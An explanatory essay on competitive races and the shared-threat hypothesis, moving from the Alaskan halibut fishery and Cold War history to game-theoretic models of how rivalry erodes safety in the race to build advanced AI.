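# Competitive races, coordination failure, and whether a shared threat makes rivals cooperate

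## Competitive races and the shared-threat hypothesis

A competitive race is a contest in which being first or ahead brings a large advantage and moving faster raises the risk of harm. Arms races are the best-known kind, but companies also race to bring out new technology, and fishing fleets race for a limited stock of fish. A race may continue even when everyone in it wishes that all would slow down. The shared-threat hypothesis is the claim that rivals who recognise a danger to all of them become able to cooperate against it. Its supporters often cite the treaty that protected the ozone layer, and in recent years many have had artificial intelligence in mind.

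### A race for halibut

The Alaskan halibut fishery of the early 1990s was a race in this sense. Regulators limited the year's catch but sold a licence to anybody with a boat. As the fleet grew, they kept shortening the season, their only way to enforce the limit. By 1992 the spring season lasted 24 hours. About 4,000 boats took part, the Los Angeles Times reported in *A Catch as Catch Can Fish Plan* (1992), and their crews worked through the night whatever the weather. A Coast Guard officer recalled logging 13 Maydays in one hour the year before, many of which other crews ignored because stopping to help could cost them a year's wages. Processors had to freeze nearly all the fish, so American fishermen earned a third to a half of the price Canadians got. Fishermen and regulators agreed that 100 boats, or at most 200, could have landed the whole quota at a normal pace.

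No captain could fix this alone. One who waited out a storm, or stopped to clean and ice each fish, would have lost part of the catch to other boats without making the season any longer. Racing made sense for each captain, but because they all raced, they ended up with low prices, bad fish and deaths at sea.

### Two games that look alike

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, reduces this to a table. Two captains, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or race. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

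| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Mutual racing is also the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that is stable because no party gains by changing its own choice alone.

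Now change one payoff. Let racing against a rival who holds back be worth 2 instead of 4, for either captain.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Each side now does best by matching the other, so the table has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3*p* for holding back and 1 + 3*p* for racing,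 so racing is better by 1 whatever A believes about B.

The two games therefore need different remedies. Rivals in a trust game need assurance, which an inspection or a visible first step may be enough to provide. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma could trust each other completely and still race, because each would gain by exploiting the other's restraint, so their incentives have to be changed.

In 1995, Alaska's regulators gave each vessel owner a guaranteed share of the halibut catch. The season grew from less than a week to about ten months (Hughes and Woodley, 2007, *Transition from open access to quota based fishery management regimes in Alaska*). In a sablefish fishery that made a similar change, the rate of fishing on high-wind days fell by 79 per cent (Pfeiffer and Gratz, 2016, *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*). Fishermen already knew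 the danger before the quotas, and a memorial at Kodiak harbour bears the names of the dead. A guaranteed share meant that a captain could stay in port during bad weather without losing fish to other boats.

Restraint also creates an opportunity for free riding, which means enjoying a common benefit without contributing to it. If half the halibut fleet had agreed to fish slowly, the other half would have gained from the agreement without joining it. A free rider need not be trying to beat anyone. A country that leaves its neighbours to pay for cleaner air may only want to save money, but if enough countries do the same, the air stays dirty.

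### The security dilemma

States face a further difficulty, because one side's defence can look like a threat to the other. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave this problem its standard definition: many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring the British any closer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German navy was a weapon against Britain, but thought the British tended to forget what their own ships could do to Germany.

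Jervis argued that the fear of being exploited, the 0 in both tables, drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state will arm at the first ambiguous sign unless it can survive being cheated, in which case it can wait to see what its rival does. He also noted that repetition makes a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, since each side can respond later to a defection. Repetition offers less reassurance in a race that one competitor expects to win permanently.

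Officials sometimes reason in these terms, though not always completely. Jervis quoted a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He left out the case in which neither country built one.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

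The claim that a shared threat will make rivals cooperate may mean any of three things, which the tables help to distinguish.

They may mean that the danger changes the payoffs. If racing by one or both sides brings a risk of disaster with an expected loss of 2 to each side, every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma falls by 2 except those for mutual restraint. Racing alone now yields 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so a side no longer gains by exploiting a cautious rival. But if the rival is already racing, joining in yields −1 and holding back yields −2, because the rival has created the danger anyway. The prisoner's dilemma has become a trust game, and mutual racing is still an equilibrium. If the expected loss were less than 1, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does only if the second racer adds more than 1 to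 each side's expected loss.

They may instead mean that recognising the danger changes each side's beliefs about what the other will do. If each can see that the other fears the disaster, both have more reason to expect restraint. This can be enough to produce cooperation in a trust game, if it moves *p* past one half, but it has no effect in a prisoner's dilemma. Beliefs can also shift towards expecting desertion. Jervis observed that a hunter who voices doubts about the others makes them more likely to desert, which then justifies the doubts.

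In the last version, facing a common enemy may lead former rivals to care how the other side fares. If each captain in the prisoner's dilemma gives the other's payoff more than one third of the weight they give their own, holding back is best whatever the other does, and the dilemma disappears. This is the most powerful of the three effects, but it requires the strongest assumption about human nature.

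Threat framing means presenting a problem as a common danger. It does not change the size of the danger, so it can only encourage cooperation by informing rivals of a harm they had overlooked, changing what they expect of each other, or changing whom they count as "us".

### From the atomic scientists to AI

Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb gave the hypothesis its most famous early form. In 1946 their new organisation, the Federation of American Scientists, published *One World or None*, a one-dollar paperback with essays by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr and others. It sold 100,000 copies. The scientists held that other advanced countries could work out how to build the bomb, and that no defence against it would ever be adequate. *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, published by Teaching Social Studies, recounts that Einstein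 saw "only one way out", a supranational organisation that would make it impossible for any country to wage war. The Federation's essay *Revisiting One World or None* (2007) praised many of the book's technical forecasts but identified one great weakness, that none of the contributors had foreseen the Cold War.

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), signed by Bertrand Russell, Einstein and nine other scholars, addressed the rivalry directly. It said that all were in peril and that "if the peril is understood" there was hope of averting it together. The text contains all three versions of the shared-threat hypothesis. The signatories argued that a nuclear war would be a disaster for every party, so victory was no longer possible. They thought abolishing hydrogen bombs would calm both sides "if each side believed that the other had carried it out sincerely". They also urged readers to remember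 their humanity "and forget the rest". But they recognized that any promise not to use such bombs faced a prisoner's dilemma. Once war broke out, both sides would build them, because a side that did so alone would win.

Ronald Reagan expressed the loyalty version in his address to the United Nations General Assembly on 21 September 1987. He said that he occasionally thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if the world faced an alien threat, and then suggested that war itself was such a threat. The rest of the speech relied little on this idea (Reagan Library transcript, 1987). Reagan demanded that the Soviet Union leave Afghanistan, announced an agreement in principle with Moscow to eliminate an entire class of nuclear missiles, and asked for more openness about Soviet forces so that arms talks could proceed with greater confidence. The two governments were bargaining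 while their differences remained. Reagan also quoted the first UN Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, who had compared the organisation to neighbours setting up a fire brigade. The comparison illustrates both a shared threat and free riding, since a household that gives nothing is still safer if the brigade puts out the fire next door.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three competing AI companies signed it (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), as did professors at Chinese universities. On its page for the *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisation wrote that one purpose was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.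 Common knowledge is something that everyone knows, and that everyone knows the others know. This fits the belief version of the hypothesis, except that a signature is much weaker evidence that a rival will slow down than that the rival is worried, because somebody who fears a technology may also want to be the one who controls it. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that when leading AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, their proposals still depended on others acting too.

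### An optimist and a sceptic

Thomas Greminger, a diplomat who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argued in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that seeing the same danger may be enough to get even rival powers to negotiate. He reasoned that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe, and that states with opposed world views have worked together on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation.

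Bruce Jones read much of the same history and was more pessimistic. In *Major Power Rivalry and the Management of Global Threats* (2021), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, he concluded that the interests of great powers align closely "only in extremis". COVID-19 exposed every country to the same disease, yet the leading powers competed. Jones acknowledged that enemies can work together, describing how American and Soviet virologists tested a new polio vaccine on millions of Soviet citizens in the 1950s. But each side had something the other needed: the American Albert Sabin had a vaccine but too few unvaccinated people to test it on, and the Soviet Union feared an epidemic. Jones advised governments to assume distrust from the start and to insist on verifying that others keep their agreements.

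Greminger claimed that fear can start a negotiation, and Jones doubted that it can carry one through. Both could be right. They disagree about whether recognising a shared threat does much by itself to make rivals cooperate, or whether rivals cooperate only where the payoffs already favour it and somebody can check compliance.

### What models, experiments and history can show

Formal models can show what follows from a set of assumptions, which is enough to rule out some claims. The arithmetic above rules out the claim that a danger to everybody must end a race, since both sides can keep racing despite it. But a model alone cannot be used to establish which payoff table describes two particular governments. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* goes further and argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international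 conflict. Real governments have more than two options, and they often see part of a rival's move before making their own.

Experiments are better at isolating causes. A researcher can keep the payoffs fixed and tell only half the players that they face a common threat. If that half behaves differently, the framing caused the difference. The researcher can also keep the wording fixed and raise the loss. But experiments are less realistic, because players usually risk small sums for about an hour and don't answer to voters or generals.

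Historical cases have real stakes, but there are few of them, and in each one many things changed at once. Even the halibut fishery, which has a clear date of reform and official accident records, is hard to interpret. Hughes and Woodley counted 33 vessels and 14 lives lost from 1989 to 1994, and 27 vessels and 11 lives from 1995 to 2005, about half as many per year. Over the same period the fleet shrank from 3,450 boats to 1,279, so the chance that a given boat would sink in a given year may not have fallen. But each remaining boat spent more days fishing, so a day at sea probably did become safer.

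## Formal models of how racing erodes safety

In the payoff tables, a halibut captain could only hold back or race. Teams developing a dangerous technology can also choose how carefully to race, and care usually takes time or money that could have gone into speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful such teams would be. The paper is about the race to build the first advanced AI, but its model fits other technology races too.

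### The basic model

Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' safety levels.

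The number μ sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, that is seldom enough to overtake a more capable rival, but if μ is 0.5, it puts even the weakest team ahead of any fully careful rival.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the difference in value between winning and seeing a rival win, as a fraction of the difference between winning and a disaster. It therefore doesn't require hatred, and a worse disaster means a lower *e*.

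Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same problem, so they choose the same *s* in equilibrium and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. This has two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* on average, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the team gains *se* each time it wins where a rival would have won. The expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
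- With probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium, the gain and loss from a small cut in safety are equal, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that number exceeds 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero at full safety. Adding teams reduces only the loss. Each team is less likely to win, so its carelessness is less likely to matter, but cutting safety helps it just as much as before.

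If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', the same balancing gives *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take the greatest risks because they rarely win and so rarely face the consequences. The overall probability of disaster is 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) when μ is less than *en* − *e* + 1, and (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

When every capability is public, the outcome depends on Δ, the leader's margin over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team must set its own safety level just below *s* − Δ, which makes winning worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team prefers to give way if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over all possible margins gives a disaster probability of 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when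 μ is less than *e*. When μ is larger, the probability includes an additional term, (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ).

With μ = 1.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No information | Teams know only their own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |

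Teams in this model cut corners even though they know exactly how dangerous their choices are and a disaster would leave all of them with nothing. As in the payoff tables, recognising the danger is not enough to stop the race, although the race is safer in all three columns when teams care less about who wins. Nobody has measured μ or *e* for a real race, so the percentages show how the pressures combine and are not forecasts.

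### Why knowledge can be dangerous

The first row of the table shows the most surprising result. With no information, both teams choose a safety level of 0.75. When they know their own capabilities, only a team with the maximum capability of 1.5 still chooses 0.75. Every other team chooses less, because a weak team has no reason to take more risk unless it knows it is weak.

Learning about rivals has a more mixed effect. A leader drops almost all its precautions if it sees a rival close behind, but can be careful if it sees a wide gap. These effects nearly cancel when enmity is 1, so the risk rises only from 50 to 52 per cent. At an enmity of 0.5 the second team concedes more readily, and public information is slightly safer than private. According to the formulas, public information is safer at any enmity below 1 if μ is smaller than *e*.

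Public information does more harm when skill matters more. For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 3, the risk is zero with no information, 15 per cent with private information and 30 per cent with public information. Under private information a careless team wins only if all the teams are weak, but under public information one can win even when both teams are strong, if they are close in skill.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but this also has an exception. With private information, *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

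### When luck decides part of the race

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete, and a number *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, and 73 per cent if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

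More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is then more likely to change the result. Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer knowing about each other. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information was riskier than private information when decisiveness (*m*) was above about 6, and safer below that. When luck matters a lot, two evenly matched states can't settle the race by dropping their precautions, so they keep them. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's strength still has reason to gamble on dropping its own. The warning against knowing too much about rivals therefore applies mainly to races in which the better competitor is nearly sure to win.

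Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. Real programmes run tests along the way, so a state that eventually loses can cause an accident first. This makes the race more dangerous, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care and can free ride on the other's. With maximum enmity, no information and equal responsibility for safety, states may take half as much care as they would if only the winner's precautions counted.

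They illustrated the model with the US-Soviet missile race. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly in response. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The episode is good evidence that a state will race harder when it overestimates a rival, but missile counts don't measure how carefully either side built them.

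Their example of rising decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and working in secret. That fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have been reason enough to hurry.

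### Choosing more than once

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. They suggested that teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others, but no team in the model can wait, catch up or punish a rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that can wait. In each period, a state may learn more about the technology, then decides whether to deploy the most powerful version it can build, a weaker version that it understands better, or nothing. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. Deployment is safe once a state reaches the highest level of knowledge.

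In this model, making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. Stafford and colleagues considered a case with fairly low enmity in which one state starts ahead. If each attempt to deploy the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20 per cent, both states can hold off while one is ahead, and they choose the weaker version if the other catches up. If the risk per attempt is below about 17 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage. Safety research that reduced the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore do more harm than good, although a much larger reduction would help. Whenever the model had several equilibria, the calculations used the least dangerous one, so these results are best cases.

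In this model, the greater danger may come from a laggard that badly wants to win and has technology good enough to give it a chance. In the 2013 model with public information, by contrast, teams that are neck and neck take the most risk. The laggard gambles because waiting would probably mean losing. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it becomes more careful. A laggard with little chance or little enmity holds off, and then a close race is more dangerous. So a third country that helps whichever side is behind would not always make the race safer. Higher enmity never makes the race safer in this model or the two earlier ones.

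When firms choose repeatedly, they can also respond to a rival's restraint by holding back themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Under some conditions, racing forever and pacing (limiting progress so that safety can keep up) are both equilibria, as in a trust game. Each firm paces because it expects the other to start racing if it doesn't. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm that cheats can then gain a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Knowledge about a rival, which was often harmful in the one-off model, helps to restrain firms when they can respond to each other.

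Repetition does not always help rivals cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the American research institute RAND, models competition between the United States and China. It begins with a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which the two sides end up sabotaging each other. Adding repeated play made the competition worse, contrary to Jervis's observation that repetition brings a prisoner's dilemma closer to a stag hunt. Having something to trade can help. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) found that a laggard may agree not to pursue a dangerous technology if the leader shares other discoveries, and that both may then want to keep the bargain without anyone to enforce it. When the rewards for being ahead are high, however, this works only for some sizes of gap between leader and laggard.

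### The prize and the number of competitors

The 2013 model takes the number of teams as given and doesn't let any drop out. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed and makes catastrophe more likely. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that succeeds.

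An invented example shows how that can be rational. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 20. Otherwise, the winner gains 10 and the other firms gain nothing. Winning is then worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, so a firm with no rivals would stop. But if a rival is going to build the technology anyway, a firm that stays out expects −8, while a firm that enters with an even chance of winning expects −5, assuming its entry does not change the risk. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' public policy school, that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

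The number of firms also affects whether extra resources make the race safer. More resources per firm always bring the goal closer. The risk of catastrophe falls if few firms are racing, because some of the extra resources go into safety, but it rises if many are. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk when only a few firms are racing. A firm that can credibly promise to go slowly may lead its rivals to slow down.

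In all these models, being first brings a large reward. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tested how that reward affects the risk of catastrophe. In the main scenario, three AI companies compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's value. Arriving a year earlier multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, so the company that arrives second may still win. The scenario assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full racing speed. The risk fell to 49 per cent when the prize was worth a quarter of the industry's value, and to 12 per cent when speed had no effect on who won the prize. The risk was 53 per cent with two companies and 81 per cent with four.

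Gan chose the starting risk and fitted the strength of competition to an assumed racing speed, so we cannot use these figures to judge how dangerous the real race is. The importance of the prize also depends on the starting risk. Competition for it accounted for 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing in the main scenario, but only 44 per cent when the starting risk was set at 25 per cent, averaged over two methods of calculation. Gan also considered companies that publish every advance immediately. None can then get ahead, so they have no reason to race, but in practice companies publish late and leave things out.

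Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that a first-mover advantage can cause firms to release products prematurely, but that firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experience. In that case, firms experiment too little because each hopes another will go first.

### Does safety always cost speed?

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers the score by exactly one unit. But Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argued that competition has pushed AI companies towards better alignment, or getting systems to do what people intend. An AI system that ignores instructions is a bad product, so a company may improve safety and sales with the same work.

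*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts much of this, noting that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality. It expects fierce competition to make companies invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. But it argues that AI companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, and cites reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers can reward a company for preventing failures they notice, but have much less opportunity to reward it for preventing a disaster that has never happened. The fixed trade-off between speed and safety therefore describes everyday reliability poorly, but is more plausible for precautions against the disasters in these models.

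Competition may offset part of the benefit of better safety research, even when companies don't have to slow down to make their systems safer. In Gan's model, companies also spend computing power on serving customers, so they can do more safety research without cutting capabilities research. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the companies kept to the same speed, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the companies respond by racing faster, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent.

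## Formal models of racing when everyone shares the disaster

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a worse disaster lowers enmity, which generally makes the race safer. This suggests that a race should stop once the shared disaster is bad enough. Several models of competition over advanced AI support that idea, but in one, the size of a shared disaster does not affect the decision to race.

### A worked example

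An example with invented numbers shows how both conclusions can be right. Two rivals compete for a prize worth 1. If both race or both hold back, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins with probability 0.9. If one or both race, there is a 15 per cent risk of a disaster that destroys the prize and inflicts a loss of *C* on each side. There is no risk if both hold back.

If the rival holds back, racing has an expected value of 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15*C*, or 0.765 − 0.15*C*, and holding back has an expected value of 0.5. Racing is therefore worse than holding back once the harm from the disaster, *C*, exceeds about 1.77, which is almost twice the value of the prize.

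Now suppose the rival races. Racing yields 0.425 − 0.15*C*, and holding back yields 0.085 − 0.15*C*. The disaster term, 0.15*C*, is the same either way, so racing is better by 0.34 however large *C* is.

As in the earlier payoff tables, a large enough disaster (here, a *C* above 1.77) turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. An even larger disaster helps further, because it reduces the trust each side needs to hold back. Holding back is the better choice when *p*, the probability that the rival holds back, is above 0.34/(0.075 + 0.15*C*). This threshold is 65 per cent if *C* is 3, 22 per cent if *C* is 10, and 7 per cent if *C* is 30. A side will race regardless of the size of the disaster only if it is certain that its rival will race.

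### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) generalized this calculation in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model for RAND, each of two countries either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates and neglects precautions. The country that develops AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, the expected harm from a riskier AGI. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

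If its rival stays at the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The expected gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the loss is *c*. If the gain is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, it is a trust game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. The dilemma can therefore end if the danger grows, the winner's advantage *A* − *B* shrinks, or acceleration becomes less likely to decide who wins.

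In this model, a country whose rival accelerates always does better by accelerating too, because *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues noted that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the danger. They also assumed that both countries perceive the same risks and benefits.

They then extended the model to many rounds, with a fixed chance of AGI arriving in each. Until it arrives, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress. If these returns are higher under restraint, they can make up for a *c* that is slightly too small. Suppose the expected gain from accelerating exceeds *c* by 0.1. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, a country needs to earn only about 0.011 more per round under restraint than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it needs to earn 0.1 more.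 Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems distant. But if faster development earns more in the meantime, as a company selling each new system might expect, *c* has to be larger than in the one-off game.

### Tan's cancellation effect

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studied two states that are close to deploying AGI. Deployment costs *I* and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the state that deploys first gets most of the value *V*, and the other gets a share *S*, which may be close to zero. If it is unsafe, each state loses *D*. The two payoffs are:

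- Deploying first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Letting the rival deploy first: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The disaster term (1 − π)*D* appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. A state prefers to go first whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π), which rises with *D*. Tan calls the range between this threshold and the lower one for rushing to deploy the "suicide region", where a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. In an invented example where *I* is 1, π is 0.9, *S* is 0 and *D* is 100, a state rushes to deploy once the prize is worth 1.1, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 12.2. If *D* is 1,000, the first threshold is still 1.1 and the second is 112. A worse disaster therefore widens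 the range of prizes for which a state deploys at an expected loss, without making either state more careful.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state can avoid disaster by not striking first, provided its rival is also deterred. In Tan's AGI race, waiting gives no protection because the rival deploys instead.

The result depends on this assumption. The comparison is between going first and letting the rival go first, at the same moment and with the same chance of safety. It leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys yet. The British railway memorandum has the same kind of omission. Tan's own model assumes that safety improves with research time, so if one state's restraint delayed the other, the risk would fall and *D* would no longer cancel.

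Tan defends the assumption by distinguishing between two stages of a race. The RAND model describes countries choosing whether to start, while Tan describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. The two models give the same result when a rival is certain to accelerate, because *c* cancels in both. They differ in whether they take that acceleration as given. Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of catastrophe. That fits the cancellation effect, but it would also fit a simple prisoner's dilemma in which both governments thought the danger was small.

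If the size of the disaster cannot stop the race, something else in the payoffs has to change. Tan considers a large deposit that the first state to deploy would forfeit if it skipped an independent safety check. Unlike *D*, this loss falls on only one state, so it doesn't cancel. To deter deployment until it benefits the two states together, the deposit would have to be 2*D*. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe, though smaller deposits would still help. Alternatively, the states could share the prize. In the invented case with *D* at 100, promising the second state about 48 per cent of the value would have the same effect as a deposit of 2*D*. Tan expects inspections to calm the race while a rival is visibly far from ready. Near the end, however, a state that is behind might learn from them that it is about to lose, and deploy something unsafe.

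### Who creates the risk

Both the RAND model and Tan's assume that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. In the worked example, suppose instead that each racer independently creates its own 15 per cent risk. The risk when both race is then 1 − 0.85², or 27.75 per cent. Against a racing rival, the payoff from racing is about 0.361 − 0.2775*C*, while the payoff from holding back is still 0.085 − 0.15*C*, so holding back is better when *C* is above about 2.17. Above that value, holding back is better whatever the rival does, so neither racer needs to trust the other.

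Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, made a different assumption, that the risk depends on how careful the winner was. They modelled two states that either race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field) or pause to make it safe. A state that holds back while its rival races still has a small chance of winning safely, so racing adds a little to the risk. In the worked example, it raises the risk from 13.5 to 15 per cent. Applying each assumption to the example gives these results:

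| Source of the 15 per cent risk | Racing stops paying against a restrained rival | Racing stops paying against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| Any racing, with no extra risk from a second racer | *C* above 1.77 | Never |
| Each racer separately | *C* above 1.77 | *C* above 2.17 |
| Only the winner's own racing | *C* above 1.96 | *C* above 21.7 |

A small change in who creates the risk can therefore decide whether the threat of a shared disaster ends the race, makes cooperation possible, or has no effect on a side facing a determined rival. A second racer may add little risk if the danger comes from the single most advanced system, but each racer adds risk if the danger comes from accidents during the race, as in the variant that Emery-Xu and colleagues studied.

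### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues also let one state start ahead, which produces four possible outcomes:

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Trust:** both pausing and both racing are equilibria.
- **Preemption:** both states race.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.

They set the risk from racing at 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers. With evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize and little luck in the contest, their formulas give Preemption when *C* is below about 1.6, Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize's value, Trust begins at 0.8 and Safe Harmony at 5.9. More luck has a similar effect, as it usually did in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

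A clear lead changes the pattern. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. Once *C* is above about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.6, so the states are in Subversion between those values and in Safe Harmony above 3.6. There is no Trust region because the states don't need to trust each other, but the disaster has to look worse before the laggard will stop.

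Roussel and colleagues presented their results as showing that a moratorium can serve each state's own interest. In their formulas, however, two states that pause still split the chances of winning a safe superintelligence. A moratorium that gave up the technology would be harder to sustain. In the worked example, if nobody got the prize under mutual restraint and a lone racer was sure to get it, racing would yield 0.85 − 0.15*C* and restraint would yield zero. Restraint would then be the better choice only if *C* were above 5.7, instead of about 2.

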